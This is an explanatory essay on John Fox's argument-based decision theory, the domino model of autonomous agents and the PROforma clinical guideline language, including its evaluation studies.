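# John Fox's domino model of autonomous agents for medical decision making

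## Before the domino model: medical decisions as argument, 1980 to 1991

The domino model is a design for autonomous agents, meaning software that sets and pursues goals and responds to events without outside help. It links six kinds of stored state, including beliefs, goals and plans, through separate kinds of reasoning, and its diagram resembles a domino tile. John Fox and his colleagues at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London published it in 1997, and it underlies PROforma, a language for writing clinical guidelines that a computer can run. One of its central ideas is that an agent should decide by collecting arguments for and against each option. Fox developed this idea during the 1980s while working on the narrower problem of how a computer might help a doctor decide.

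Fox, who died in 2021, came to computing from psychology. According to Wyatt's *Recollections of John Fox* (2022), he took a doctorate at Cambridge, did postdoctoral work in the United States with Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of artificial intelligence, and had his own research unit at the cancer charity from 1981. He had concluded from his early laboratory studies that a qualitative account describes human decisions at least as well as a numerical one.

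The programs that followed belong to clinical decision support, software that offers clinicians information, options or recommendations about a patient but leaves the decision to them. *AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance* (2024), a study of obstetricians and midwives, still defines such systems as sources of information and not as autonomous decision makers. When Fox began, the field had two traditions. The first was statistical programs, which dated from the 1960s. The best known was F. T. de Dombal's program for abdominal pain. The second was "expert systems" such as MYCIN, which by the end of the 1970s applied if-then rules taken from specialists. Decision theorists distrusted expert systems as ad hoc.

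### The classical recipe and two complaints

The decision theorists had a clear standard to hold the rules against. Dennis Lindley, a statistician whose textbook Fox liked to quote, gave it in three steps. Assign a probability to everything uncertain. Assign a utility, a number for how good or bad it would be, to every consequence. Then take the action with the highest expected utility,

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

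where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o* of action *a*. Lindley thought that anyone who departs from this procedure will end up in demonstrable absurdity.

Fox complained that the numbers are often unavailable. *Probability, logic and the cognitive foundations of rational belief* (Fox, 2003) notes that medicine has surprisingly little epidemiology to draw on. Except for the few diseases that have justified a regional or national survey, nobody knows precisely how common a disease is or how often it produces a given symptom, and doctors may have no basis for estimating either, even in the community where they work. Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief and revise them by Bayes' theorem as evidence arrives. They fill the gap with subjective probabilities, defined by the bets a person would accept. In *Symbolic Decision Theory and Autonomous Systems*, Fox and Krause (1991)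 thought it unclear what such numbers represent. They found utilities no easier. A drug may be painless, cheap and easy to take at home, while surgery succeeds more often but may damage the patient's quality of life for years, and it is hard to see what single scale measures both.

His other complaint was that the method needs a list of options before any calculation can begin, and Lindley admitted that "we can provide no scientific advice" on how to draw one up. Much of a doctor's job is working out what the diagnosis might be. A doctor may not even know which decision to make: whether to attempt a diagnosis, go straight to treatment because the case is urgent, or refer the patient to somebody more experienced. Fox, Cooper and Glasspool (2013) repeated both complaints two decades later in *A Canonical Theory of Dynamic Decision-Making*.

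The complaint about options has held up better than the complaint about numbers. In *Responses to "An AI view of the treatment of uncertainty"*, a debate published by Clark, Baldwin and colleagues in 1988, the statistician David Spiegelhalter answered the complaint about numbers. He said a program can treat a probability as unknown, give it a spread of values that reflects how vague the estimate is, and revise that spread as cases accumulate. New methods for drawing the relationships between symptoms and diseases as a graph had made the computation manageable. But this approach handles poor numbers only once the graph exists. A program still needs another way to recognise that a decision is due and to determine which diseases belong in the graph.

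### The 1980 comparison

Fox also had some evidence that a diagnostic program could work without numerical probabilities. In *Alternatives to Bayes?*, Fox, Barber and Bardhan (1980) compared a successful Bayesian program for diagnosing dyspepsia (indigestion) with a set of rules modelled closely on clinical thinking. They tested both on the records of about 400 patients, each reliably diagnosed with one of five gastrointestinal conditions. The Bayesian program computed the probability of each condition from the patient's symptoms. The rules contained no figures. A typical rule was that if the patient is elderly and has lost weight, then cancer may be present. The rule-based program counted the points for and against each condition and chose the one with the highest ratio of pros to cons.

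Both programs diagnosed roughly 70% of the patients correctly, and the rules needed only half the available symptom data. A 70% success rate is respectable in gastroenterology, where diagnosis from the patient's history alone is often much less accurate.

Though small and limited to one specialty, this study counts against the claim that a program without probabilities must diagnose markedly worse, but it doesn't show much more than that. With 400 patients, either score could be off by four or five percentage points by chance, enough to hide a modest difference. Every patient had one of five known conditions, so neither program had to list the options, the task that Fox accused classical theory of neglecting. An average can also hide failures on rare diseases. Fox and Krause cite a computer simulation by T. Chard in which a purely symbolic system behaved differently from a probabilistic one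 only when the diagnosis was uncommon, with a prior probability of 3% or less. Chard concluded that the symbolic approach would lose nothing as long as it could pick up the less common conditions. That is a major qualification in medicine, where a rare disease may be the most dangerous one to miss.

Decision theory can also be used to choose which test to do next. Kalagnanam and Henrion (1988), in *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis*, compared expert mechanics' rules for testing faulty motorcycle engines with an algorithm that used estimated failure probabilities and the time each test took. The algorithm had the lower expected time to diagnosis. Failure rates are presumably easier to estimate for engines than for patients, but the result suggests that the saving in data is not unique to rules. Fox, Barber and Bardhan claimed only that the rule-based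 approach "may have considerable potential".

### What an argument contains

Despite the good scores, the rules could still be criticised as ad hoc, so Fox developed a theory to answer that criticism, which he called symbolic decision theory. His retrospective *The CREDO stack* divides it into four patterns of reasoning. The program first reasons from its beliefs about the patient to a goal, such as explaining a loss of weight. It then generates candidates, which are options that might achieve the goal, and admits only those with a valid argument in their favour. Next, it builds the arguments for and against each candidate. Finally, it aggregates the arguments to rank the candidates in order of preference.

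An argument in this theory has three parts: a claim, the grounds for it, and a qualifier that states how the argument bears on the claim. Fox and Krause write

KB ⊢ (P, S, G),

to be read as "from the knowledge base KB the program can derive the claim P, with qualifier S, on grounds G". In their stock example the claim is that the patient has cancer. The grounds are the facts that she is elderly and has lost weight, together with the piece of medical theory that connects those facts to cancer, and the qualifier is "supported". An ordinary logical proof establishes its conclusion outright. An argument of this kind gives only a reason to believe it, and there may be equally valid reasons against. Fox, Krause and Elvang-Gøransson (1993), in *Argumentation as a General Framework for Uncertain Reasoning*, later gave the scheme a formal logic and acknowledged a debt to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin,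 who had analysed everyday arguments into a claim, its data and a warrant that joins the two.

Two arguments for the same claim count as distinct if they differ in their grounds or in their qualifier. Anatomy, a theory of causes and statistics can therefore all support the same diagnosis. Fox and Krause kept these bodies of theory separate because nobody could guarantee that they were consistent with one another.

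The simplest version has four qualifiers. An argument may confirm a claim, eliminate it, support it or oppose it. From these the program assigns each candidate to classes of belief:

| Class | Condition |
|---|---|
| Conceivable | No argument eliminates the candidate |
| Possible | It is conceivable, and at least one argument supports it |
| Plausible | It is possible, and no argument opposes it |
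| Confirmed | It is conceivable, and at least one argument confirms it |

Suppose cancer is a candidate diagnosis for the elderly patient. Nothing is known against it, so it is conceivable. Her age and weight loss are an argument for it, which makes it possible and, for now, plausible. If a scan is then clear, and the program's medical theory treats that as an argument against cancer, the candidate drops back to possible. A positive biopsy would confirm it. An argument that eliminated cancer would override even a confirmation, because a confirmed candidate must still be conceivable.

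Fox had been asking for distinctions like these since *Three Arguments for Extending the Framework of Probability* (1985), where he wanted to represent possibility and plausibility alongside probability and said he intended no challenge to classical methods. Fox and Krause conceded that the classes are coarse. A candidate with ten supporting arguments and one weak objection is only possible, while a candidate with one weak supporting argument and no objections is plausible.

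The scheme, coarse or not, was enough to run a sizeable program, the Oxford System of Medicine. Fox's laboratory carried out this five-year project in the late 1980s with Oxford University Press and three general practitioners. Wyatt describes a knowledge base of many thousands of facts, with only a handful of general rules to operate on them. *The design of the Oxford System of Medicine* (Gordon, O'Neil and colleagues, 1990) presents the system as a prototype for use during the consultation. The system used the four qualifiers, as did a version for cancer medicine.

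The Oxford system also began to address the problem of how to identify the options. It stored each type of decision as an explicit template that specified which theories to consult, which kinds of argument to look for and what condition an option had to meet to become a candidate. For a diagnosis, the relevant theory was symptomatology, the arguments were causal, and any disease that met the condition for "possible" became a candidate. A template could also specify when the decision was needed. A diagnosis was needed when an abnormal observation had no known cause, and the decision ended when the cause was confirmed.

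### Strength and dependence

When the program had to rank candidates, the simplest method, dating from 1980, was to count the arguments for and against each one and prefer the candidate with the highest ratio of pros to cons. Fox and colleagues later described a variant that uses the difference instead. The two methods can produce different rankings. For example, a candidate with two arguments for and one against ranks above a candidate with five for and three against by ratio, but below it by difference.

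A Bayesian will object that any such count ignores how strong the arguments are. A positive biopsy is much stronger evidence than a vague ache, but a count gives them one point each. A Bayesian calculation weights each finding by how much more often it occurs with the disease than without it. Counting also ignores dependence between findings. If loss of appetite caused the loss of weight, a program that scores both counts much the same evidence twice. In the 1988 debate, Spiegelhalter also pointed out that an expert system handles many similar cases, and argued that only the probability calculus offers a systematic way to criticise and improve the system as their results come in. A tally of pros and cons has no obvious part to adjust after a run of wrong diagnoses.

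Fox replied that the framework allows numbers. Where probabilities are available, a designer can use them in place of the qualifiers without changing the rest of the framework. Fox and Krause reserved the symbolic version for the more common case in which the data are missing, and warned that fine numerical distinctions would then give an "illusory precision". Among the laboratory's later programs, CAPSULE, which advised on prescriptions, counted every argument equally, while RAGs, which assessed inherited cancer risk, gave each one a weight from 1 to 3.

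The 1993 paper shows how the numerical version works. Suppose that one argument supports cancer with strength 0.7 and another with strength 0.5, both figures being arbitrary. A rule that goes back to the mathematician Bernoulli combines them as

0.7 + 0.5 − (0.7 × 0.5) = 0.85.

This rule accounts for the strength of the arguments but assumes that the two symptoms are independent. If the second argument merely repeated the first, the answer should have stayed at 0.7. The sum also leaves out any evidence against cancer, which the program has to total separately. Fox and colleagues acknowledged the independence assumption and pointed to a fuller version that allows for dependence. Simple Bayesian programs often make the same assumption. Still, the reply to the Bayesian is only half complete, because a plain count ignores dependence even when explicit grounds let a reader see that two arguments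 rest on the same fact.

By 1988 the two sides disagreed less than their rhetoric suggested. Fox mocked the "Bayesian church" and wrote that numbers are tools and "not revelation". Spiegelhalter granted that probability doesn't suit everything people call uncertainty, and that a program might use qualitative arguments as a first pass or to structure the problem.

### From advice to autonomy

Fox and Krause took the work on structuring the problem further in 1991. They argued that existing theories could neglect it because decision aids had a knowledgeable user who noticed that a decision was needed and supervised the result. Without such a user, the program has to do that work itself. They defined an agent as autonomous if it can set and achieve goals, and respond adaptively to events, without external advice or assistance. Their example was HOMER, another group's simulated submersible. HOMER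 is told to collect a package from a pier, plans a route, meets a large ship in its path and has to plan again.

For decisions they added a second definition. To count as an autonomous decision maker, an agent must be able to raise questions for itself and settle them, whether they concern how things stand around it or which actions would serve its goals. Classical theory had plenty to offer on resolving questions. Posing them was the new requirement, and Fox and Krause listed what such an agent should be able to ask itself:

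- What is the problem, and what do I need to know or do?
- What do I know that is relevant to this decision?
- What are the possible options, and how could I find out?
- What justifies this belief or preference, and is the argument for it still valid?
- Am I thinking about this decision in the right way?

The Oxford system already suggested answers to some of these questions. Its decision templates point to the relevant theories and the rules for proposing candidates. Stored grounds allow a program to check whether a belief has lost its support, for instance when a drug the patient is taking could have caused the abnormal finding. The first question requires the program to represent its goals explicitly. The last requires it to examine its own assumptions, an ability that Fox and Krause called reflection and considered perhaps the hardest theoretical problem ahead of them.

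In 1991 they sketched a design with four layers. Medical knowledge lay at the bottom, with knowledge about types of decision above it and the general decision procedure above that. A control layer at the top would respond to events, start and stop decisions, and maintain the agent's beliefs and goals. They had not yet built it, and the laboratory gave work on autonomous systems a lower priority than programs that advise a doctor.

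## The domino model step by step, 1997 to 2013

In 1997, Subrata Das, Fox and two colleagues published the domino model, which gave a full design for the control layer that Fox and Krause had only sketched in 1991. They kept the four patterns of reasoning from symbolic decision theory, which lead from beliefs about a patient to a ranking of the options. Fox recalls in his retrospective that they added planning and plan execution. An advisory program can stop at the ranking, but an autonomous agent also has to choose an option, act on it and notice if the choice was a mistake.

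### Six states in a loop

The diagram has six nodes. Each node holds one type of information, and the arrows between them stand for the processes that update it. Fox gives every node a clinical equivalent:

| State | In a clinic |
|---|---|
| Situation beliefs | Patient data |
| Problem goals | Clinical goals |
| Candidate solutions | Possible diagnoses or treatments |
| Commitments | Selected diagnoses or treatments |
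| Plans | Treatments and care plans |
| Actions | Clinical orders |

The left half of the diagram shows decision making. The agent's beliefs lead to goals, goals lead to candidates, and arguments about the candidates lead to commitments. The right half shows planning and action, in which commitments lead to plans and plans lead to actions, whose results return as new beliefs. A decision about what to believe, such as accepting a diagnosis, changes the agent's beliefs without any action in between.

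The processes can run without waiting for a fixed turn. In a simulation that Fox and colleagues describe, they all monitor a shared memory, and each one runs whenever a change there satisfies one of its rules. A new belief can therefore trigger a new goal, and that goal can trigger a search for candidates, while an earlier plan is still under way.

### From weight loss to a diagnosis

Fox and colleagues explain the model with a patient called Joan Smith, who has been losing weight rapidly for no obvious reason. That belief triggers the first arrow. The process combines it with the general medical knowledge that unexplained weight loss needs an explanation, and produces the goal of finding the cause. Goals can also produce sub-goals. Goals are meant to keep the agent's behaviour coherent over time, since a goal can persist while the decisions and plans that serve it change.

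The new goal triggers the search for candidates. The agent uses the goal, its beliefs about Joan and its medical knowledge to list possible causes, some physical and some psychological. Fox and colleagues recommend that an agent reuse a solution that has worked before, and use general problem-solving methods if it has none.

This arrow partly addresses Fox's old complaint that classical decision theory offers no help in listing the options. It includes listing options as a task in the model, but the quality of the list depends on the knowledge and method the designer supplies. In 2013 the software that ran PROforma could only retrieve options from a knowledge base, so a disease that nobody had entered could never become a candidate.

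Once the agent has candidates, it can work out what other information it needs. Fox and colleagues describe its medical knowledge as a network of concepts. A gastric ulcer (an ulcer of the stomach) is a kind of peptic ulcer, which is a kind of disease. The network links gastric ulcers to vomiting blood and peptic ulcers to pain after meals. Gastric ulcers inherit the link to pain after meals from peptic ulcers, so the agent has reason to ask Joan about both symptoms. Each answer becomes a belief, and each relevant belief triggers the agent to construct arguments for or against the candidates.

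The table below is an invented example, not medical guidance. A plus marks an argument for the diagnosis, and a minus marks an argument against it.

| Finding | Gastric ulcer | Stomach cancer | Depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid weight loss | + | + | + |
| Pain after meals | + | | |
| Vomiting of blood | + | + | |
| Aged 35 | | − | |
| Takes no anti-inflammatory painkillers | − | | |
| Cheerful mood | | | − |
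| **Pros minus cons** | **3 − 1 = 2** | **2 − 1 = 1** | **1 − 1 = 0** |

The agent ranks gastric ulcer first and cancer second. Subtracting minuses from pluses assumes that all arguments have equal weight, which Bayesians objected to. In *Arguing about beliefs and actions*, Fox and Parsons show that if a plus means only that a finding raises the probability of a diagnosis by some unknown amount, and a minus that it lowers it, then one plus and one minus together could raise the probability, lower it or leave it unchanged. They accept equal strength as a working assumption when nobody knows how the arguments compare.

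Aggregation need not be arithmetic. Fox and colleagues describe an agent with one reason to prefer A, one reason to prefer B, and a third that casts doubt on the reason for A. Other things being equal, the agent should prefer B, and it can reach that preference by logic alone.

### When the agent may commit

Once the agent has ranked the options, Fox and colleagues allow it to commit to a decision if it can determine that no further information would change its preference. It may also commit if some missing information would change the preference but would cost more to obtain than a wrong decision would.

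In Joan's case, ulcer leads cancer by one point. An endoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera into the stomach and can take a tissue sample, might easily reverse the order, and the burden of the test is far smaller than the harm of treating a cancer as an ulcer. The agent should therefore wait for the test. Suppose the camera shows an ulcer and the sample contains no cancer cells. Ulcer gains a pro and rises to 3, while cancer gains a con and falls to 0. If the only remaining test could move each score by at most one point, ulcer could not drop below 2 and neither rival could rise above 1. That test could not change which diagnosis leads, so the agent may accept ulcer as the diagnosis.

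The part of the rule about costs is harder to apply. It requires the agent to put the cost of a test and the harm of an error on one scale, the sort of measurement Fox had said is rarely available in medicine. It also leaves out how likely the test is to prevent an error. Suppose a test costs 50, a wrong decision costs 1,000, and the test has a one in a hundred chance of preventing the error. The expected saving is only 10, so a decision theorist would skip the test. Under the rule as written, the agent is not allowed to commit yet, because 50 is less than 1,000. This literal reading favours more testing than classical theory does. Erring that way may be safer in medicine, though tests bring their own delays and risks.

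The simulation had an intermediate option, a provisional commitment, which the agent doesn't act on until it has investigated further. A cardiology agent receives the record of a Mrs Smith, an elderly patient with chest pain, and infers a possible heart attack. It raises sub-goals to relieve her pain and prevent clotting, and finds two candidate drugs, aspirin and clopidogrel. Both are effective and easy to obtain, but aspirin is also cheap, so the agent prefers it. Because the condition is dangerous, the agent commits to aspirin only provisionally, which triggers a goal to consult a second agent that specialises in drug safety. The second agent finds that Mrs Smith has gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach that aspirin makes worse. The first agent requests the reasons, adds the argument against aspirin to its own memory and switches to clopidogrel.

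Fox and colleagues built this example to illustrate the mechanism and do not claim that it is medically realistic. It shows that the loop can run on a computer and that an agent can change its decision for a stated reason. But the published arguments don't quite explain the switch. Aspirin began with one more argument in its favour than clopidogrel, and the gastritis supplied one against it, so a plain count of pros and cons gives a tie. Fox and colleagues must have left out some detail that decided the choice.

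### Accepting a belief and adopting a plan

In diagnosing Joan, the agent commits to the belief that she has a gastric ulcer. This belief triggers a new goal, which is to decide how best to treat the ulcer. The left half of the domino then runs again, this time with treatments as the candidates and arguments about their efficacy, side effects, cost and interactions with other drugs. The agent then commits to a plan, which may be a single prescription or a programme of care with many steps.

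Fox and colleagues treat these two commitments differently. Whether a belief is acceptable does not depend on the agent's goals. Joan either has an ulcer or she doesn't, regardless of what anyone hopes to do about it. A plan holds only as long as its goal does, so if the ulcer heals, the agent has no further reason to continue the treatment. This separation keeps the agent from believing whatever would be convenient. It is incomplete, though, because the commitment rule weighs the drawbacks of gathering more information against the harm of being wrong, and how harmful it would be to mistake a cancer for an ulcer depends on what the agent is trying to achieve for Joan.

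Fox and Parsons draw a similar distinction by examining the arguments themselves. Symptoms support a diagnosis of cancer by making it more credible. When people say that a patient's condition supports chemotherapy, they mean that the condition is intolerable and something ought to be done about it, which is a value judgement. Fox and Parsons therefore propose separate logics for beliefs, for values and for the expected value that results from combining them.

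Fox and Parsons give the example of a patient with polyps in the colon. The polyps may become cancerous, cancer may kill, and loss of life is intolerable. The argument for surgery is that it would prevent the cancer, and the argument against is that it has unpleasant side effects. Before it commits to surgery, the agent needs one statement that side effects are preferable to death and another that nothing vetoes the operation. They note that the second statement ends the deliberation by recording that the agent has considered all the possible arguments.

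Subtraction can fail badly when the arguments concern values. If one argument marks an outcome as absolutely desirable and another marks it as absolutely undesirable, Fox and Parsons do not let the two cancel out. Their example is euthanasia, where a prohibition on killing may conflict with the wish to end a loved one's intolerable pain. Their system flags a contradiction, which some other form of reasoning has to resolve.

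### Acting and revising

A commitment to a plan triggers the right half of the domino. The process that carries out the plan uses the plan, its goal, and the agent's current beliefs and general knowledge to determine which steps to take and when. It may run the steps in sequence or reschedule them as circumstances change. A step that cannot be divided further is an action. An action's preconditions can concern the situation or the available resources, and the agent performs the action as soon as they hold, without making another decision.

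To continue the invented details, suppose Joan's plan is a drug to reduce stomach acid and a weight check after six weeks. Before prescribing, the agent confirms that she has no recorded allergy to the drug and that the pharmacy stocks it. Six weeks later the pain has gone, but she is still losing weight. The agent adds the measurement to its beliefs as evidence against the ulcer being the full explanation. It then reactivates the goal of finding the cause, and the best-supported candidate may now be cancer, depression or something that was not on the original list.

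Being able to return to earlier steps matters because, as Fox wrote in 2016, any clinical plan may prove to be mistaken. For the same reason, the agent has to monitor its surroundings for changes that affect its goals. If a planned action loses its preconditions, the agent should postpone or drop it. If new data undermine an earlier decision, it should reconsider the options. In the simulation, the program stores every item in memory with the grounds for believing it, including the goal and assumptions behind it, and uses these to keep its beliefs consistent. However, the simulated agents could also make a firm commitment, which Fox and colleagues define as irreversible, and that would be dangerous for a diagnosis like Joan's.

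### From logics to signatures

In the 1997 version, each arrow was a specialised logic with its own axioms and rules of inference. Separate logics are useful because ordinary logic derives true statements from other true statements, but a goal such as "find the cause" is not true or false in that way, an argument only lends support, and a plan has to refer to time. According to Fox's retrospective, the complete model used modal logics, which add operators for notions such as belief, and temporal logic, which represents when statements are true. Das and his colleagues expressed the model in R2L, an extended logic programming language. Programs in such languages consist largely of facts and rules from which the computer derives conclusions. R2L later evolved into PROforma.

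The formal work answered part of the criticism that argument-based programs were ad hoc. Fox and Parsons report a proof that, when the signs stand for increases and decreases in probability, argumentation about beliefs derives all the correct inferences and no incorrect ones. For their logics of value, Fox and Parsons offered only a first attempt at definitions and left the formal step from an action to its consequences for future work. An agent would need that step to choose Joan's treatment.

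By 2013 Fox had loosened the tie to any particular logic. *A Canonical Theory of Dynamic Decision-Making* restates the domino model as ten "canons", functions that any general decision-maker needs in some form. They cover the maintenance of beliefs, the steps from goals to commitment, the execution of plans, action, monitoring and learning. Each canon has a signature, a device from software engineering that specifies the types of input and output and leaves open how to get from one to the other. The canons at the centre of a decision look like this, with an arrow in place of the horizontal line that Fox and colleagues use:

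| Function | Signature | Joan Smith |
|---|---|---|
| Raise a goal | Belief × Ontology → Goal | Unexplained weight loss leads to the goal of finding its cause |
| Raise a sub-goal | Goal × Ontology → Goal | Finding the cause leads to the goal of choosing a test |
| Generate candidates | Goal × Belief × Ontology → Candidate | Ulcer, cancer and depression become options |
| Construct reasons | Candidate × Goal × Belief × Ontology → Candidate × Reason | Pain after meals supports ulcer |
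| Aggregate reasons | Goal × Candidate × Reason → Candidate × Merit | Ulcer scores 2 and cancer 1 |
| Accept a belief | Candidate × Merit × Ontology → Belief | Joan has a gastric ulcer |
| Adopt a plan | Goal × Candidate × Merit × Ontology → Goal × Plan | Treat the ulcer with an acid-reducing drug |

The multiplication sign means "together with", and "ontology" means the agent's general knowledge, as opposed to its beliefs about this patient. The last two rows show how the two commitments differ, with a goal on both sides when the agent adopts a plan and on neither side when it accepts a belief.

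The restatement went further than Fox's earlier concession to numbers, since its signature for aggregation fits Bayes' theorem or expected utility as well as a count of pros and cons. Experience with psychological models had led Fox and colleagues in this direction. They had compared rule-based, Bayesian and neural-network models of human decisions and found that very different mechanisms could reproduce the same behaviour about equally well. A person's knowledge often mattered more than the mechanism the model assumed.

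### What the domino adds to the BDI model

Fox and colleagues call the domino "an enhanced BDI agent model". BDI stands for beliefs, desires and intentions, and the BDI model is a standard agent design based on the ideas of the philosopher Michael Bratman. A BDI agent keeps beliefs about its surroundings and forms desires, which are its current goals. Where the world doesn't match those goals, it adopts intentions, which are plans it has committed to carry out. The domino has counterparts for all three. Fox explained in 2020 that a domino agent can also come up with rival beliefs, goals or plans and weigh the arguments for each before it commits itself.

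In Joan's case, the agent uses the extra machinery between noticing her weight loss and accepting an ulcer as the explanation. During that time it stores three rival explanations and the arguments for each, without believing any of them. If the ulcer later looks doubtful, the agent can return to the alternatives and their stored arguments. This is an advantage in what the agent can represent, but comparing the designs cannot show whether it makes better decisions than a well-built BDI agent.

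### The limits that Fox and colleagues conceded

Fox and colleagues admit that the canons in the 2013 version are too general to predict in detail how people think, and so cannot be falsified as a theory of human decision-making. They did show that the canons fit an established model of how the brain controls non-routine behaviour, and they used them to describe a card-sorting test in which the experimenter changes the sorting rule without warning. Some patients with frontal lobe damage keep following the old rule. The canons are compatible with explaining this as either a failure to monitor feedback or a failure to switch plans, so the patients' errors give the framework little support.

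They reply that the canons are a framework for description and design, meant to give psychologists, logicians and engineers a common vocabulary and to let engineers assemble decision systems from standard parts without knowing how each part works inside. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of vagueness, since such a framework, like a wiring standard, isn't expected to make predictions. But it also limits what conformity to the canons can guarantee, because a component that assigned merit to Joan's diagnoses at random would satisfy the signature for aggregation as well as a careful one would.

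Learning is the least developed of the ten. Its two signatures specify only that experience should add new scenarios and new tasks to the agent's knowledge. The simulation included two simple mechanisms. One stored a record of each decision with the goal and beliefs behind it. The other counted how often the agent had made each choice in a given context, so that the counts could weight later decisions. Counting alone can reinforce mistakes, because an agent that had wrongly diagnosed ulcers in ten patients like Joan would be more likely to diagnose an ulcer in an eleventh. Fox and colleagues called learning a major challenge for general theories of this kind, and the PROforma standard of the time did not support it.

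## PROforma: the model as a working language, and its clinical trials, 1996 to 2026

The domino model contains no medical knowledge. To use it in a clinic, designers have to specify which options a decision about asthma or breast cancer involves, which facts count for and against each one, and what should happen after the decision. They write these details in PROforma.

Fox, Johns and colleagues (1996) presented the language in *PROforma*, a year before the article on the domino model was published. Fox later wrote that PROforma evolved from R2L, the language of that article. This is consistent with the dates, because R2L may have been developed before the article was published. The 1996 paper already cites a 1995 conference paper in which Fox, Das and two colleagues described an architecture for autonomous agents in safety-critical applications.

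PROforma's main competitor at the time was the Arden syntax, a standard format that stores medical knowledge as separate rules linking a situation to an action. Such a rule can trigger a warning about a dangerous prescription, but the format is poorly suited to representing guidelines that involve several decisions over weeks or months.

### From arrows to tasks

PROforma represents the domino's reasoning processes as tasks, which a designer fills in rather like forms. The arrows in the left half of the domino become one type of task, the decision. The arrows in the right half become plans, which contain other tasks, including smaller plans. Two simpler types of task connect the agent to the outside world. An action makes something happen, such as an injection, and an enquiry obtains information, such as a laboratory result.

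The designer first draws the guideline as a diagram of tasks and then fills in the details of each one. All four types share some attributes, while decisions and plans add their own:

| Attribute | Tasks that have it | What the designer enters |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | All | What the task is for |
| Trigger | All | An event that starts the task |
| Preconditions | All | What must be true before the task can start |
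| Postconditions | All | What should be true once the task has finished |
| Candidates | Decisions | The options |
| Argument rules | Decisions | The pros and cons of each option, and when they apply |
| Commitment rules | Decisions | When the arguments justify choosing an option |
| Sources and mandatory information | Decisions | Where to find the relevant data, and which items are essential |
| Component tasks | Plans | The steps, with any constraints on their order |
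| Termination and abort conditions | Plans | When the plan has succeeded, and when to abandon it |

This translation loses some of the domino's flexibility. A domino agent that learns of Joan Smith's weight loss derives the goal of finding its cause. In PROforma, a designer would write the diagnostic decision in advance and set weight loss as its trigger.

### A patient with high blood pressure

Sutton, Taylor and Earle (2006), in *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines*, describe a guideline small enough to follow from start to finish. Their system allows pharmacists to monitor people with high blood pressure, who then need fewer visits to their doctor. Its top-level plan contains:

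- one enquiry, for the patient's data
- three decisions, about urgent referral, treatment and monitoring
- four actions, which are to refer the patient urgently or to ask for a return visit in two, four or eight weeks
- one smaller plan, for changing the medication

Suppose Tom has a target blood pressure of 140 over 90 and a reading of 156 over 94, his second high reading in a row. Tom and the thresholds are invented. The pharmacist answers the enquiry by entering the reading. The decision about urgent referral contains an argument for referral that applies if the upper figure exceeds 200. Tom's is 156, so the system does not recommend urgent referral.

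The diagram has an arrow from this decision to the action of referring the patient, so the action cannot start until the decision is complete. The action also has a precondition, that the decision came out in favour of referral. Tom's case does not meet this precondition, so the action never starts.

The treatment decision contains an argument for changing the medication after two readings above the target. That argument applies to Tom, so the smaller plan starts and provides his doctor with advice on the change. The doctor phones Tom to arrange it. The monitoring decision favours a return visit in two weeks because his medication is changing, and the matching action is to ask him to come back then.

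Sutton and colleagues left some choices to the doctor. If Tom needed a second drug, the doctor would select it. The guideline could in principle have covered that choice too, but they thought people's confidence would be easier to win if doctors kept the more detailed decisions.

A PROforma guideline can also respond to events outside its main sequence. The 1996 paper describes an acute asthma guideline in which two "watchdog" decisions monitor the patient's record for hazards while the ordinary tasks proceed.

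### What the language gained and what it lacked

Dividing a guideline into tasks makes it modular, so a designer can reuse a task in another guideline. The same software, called an engine, can run a guideline for asthma or for breast cancer. Sutton and Fox published a formal definition of PROforma in 2003, and two engines were available by 2006: Arezzo, a commercial product from InferMed, and Tallis, from Fox's laboratory.

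Fox also considered PROforma easy for clinicians to read, and wrote that many had built working models themselves. Sutton and colleagues, however, found the language adequate for the medical reasoning but inconvenient to read and write. They drew the guideline in UML, a general-purpose notation for software design, to discuss it with clinicians, and translated it into PROforma later. One likely reason is that a PROforma diagram shows where the decisions occur but not the arguments inside them, while the UML diagrams printed the conditions beside the arrows. The team's criticism is somewhat more credible because Sutton had helped to define the language and had little reason to disparage it.

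PROforma's handling of goals was a deeper weakness. Peleg and colleagues compared PROforma with five other languages that represent guidelines as networks of tasks. Fox, Alabassi and colleagues, in *Modelling Clinical Goals*, report that the six had similar abilities in many respects and that all of them handled goals poorly. They note that PROforma's formal definition left goals out. In Arezzo, a goal consisted of a verb and an object, such as "manage: hypertension", and the engine ended a task once its goal was true. In Tallis, a goal was only text.

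This matters when a treatment fails. If Tom's new drug didn't lower his blood pressure, the system could respond only if its designer had foreseen the failure and written a task for it. Fox and colleagues proposed that the engine search a store of tasks for another with the same goal, then check that its preconditions suited the patient and that its postconditions had no unacceptable consequences. They had not yet automated this process. PROforma was therefore weakest at keeping a goal while changing the plan, which the domino model depends on and which is one of the features that distinguish an autonomous agent from a flowchart.

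### Trials on simulated patients

Most of the evidence that PROforma helps clinicians comes from experiments on invented or past cases. The first practical application, CAPSULE, offered general practitioners a short list of drugs for common conditions, with the arguments for and against each. Walton and colleagues tested it on simulated cases in 1997. Fox, Patkar and colleagues (2006), in *PROforma guidelines and care pathways*, report that the accuracy of decisions improved by about 30% and that the doctors also decided faster.

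In *Computer support for interpreting family histories of breast and ovarian cancer*, Emery, Walton and colleagues (2000) tested RAGs, the program for assessing inherited cancer risk. Thirty-six general practitioners each managed 18 invented cases, six with RAGs, six with pen and paper, and six with Cyrillic, a program that draws family trees and calculates risks for clinical geneticists. Three experts had agreed in advance whether each woman should stay with her own doctor or go to a breast unit or a genetics clinic. The median score was six correct decisions out of six with RAGs and three out of six with either alternative. RAGs took 51 seconds longer per case than pen and paper.

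That is a large effect, but it is hard to know how much of it came from argumentation. RAGs recommended what to do with the patient, whereas Cyrillic gave a numerical risk that most of the doctors could not translate into a decision. RAGs also had a simpler interface. Only three of the doctors had the paper guidelines in their consulting rooms, so a printed flowchart might have closed part of the gap.

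LISA advised on doses of chemotherapy for children with acute lymphoblastic leukaemia. Bury and colleagues published a trial of it in 2005 that used the records of past cases. According to the 2006 review by Fox and colleagues, clinicians departed from the treatment protocol on 37% of occasions without the program and on none with it. Of the 36 clinicians, 35 said they would use LISA if it were routinely available. Fox and colleagues called the trial "indicative rather than definitive" because the cases were retrospective.

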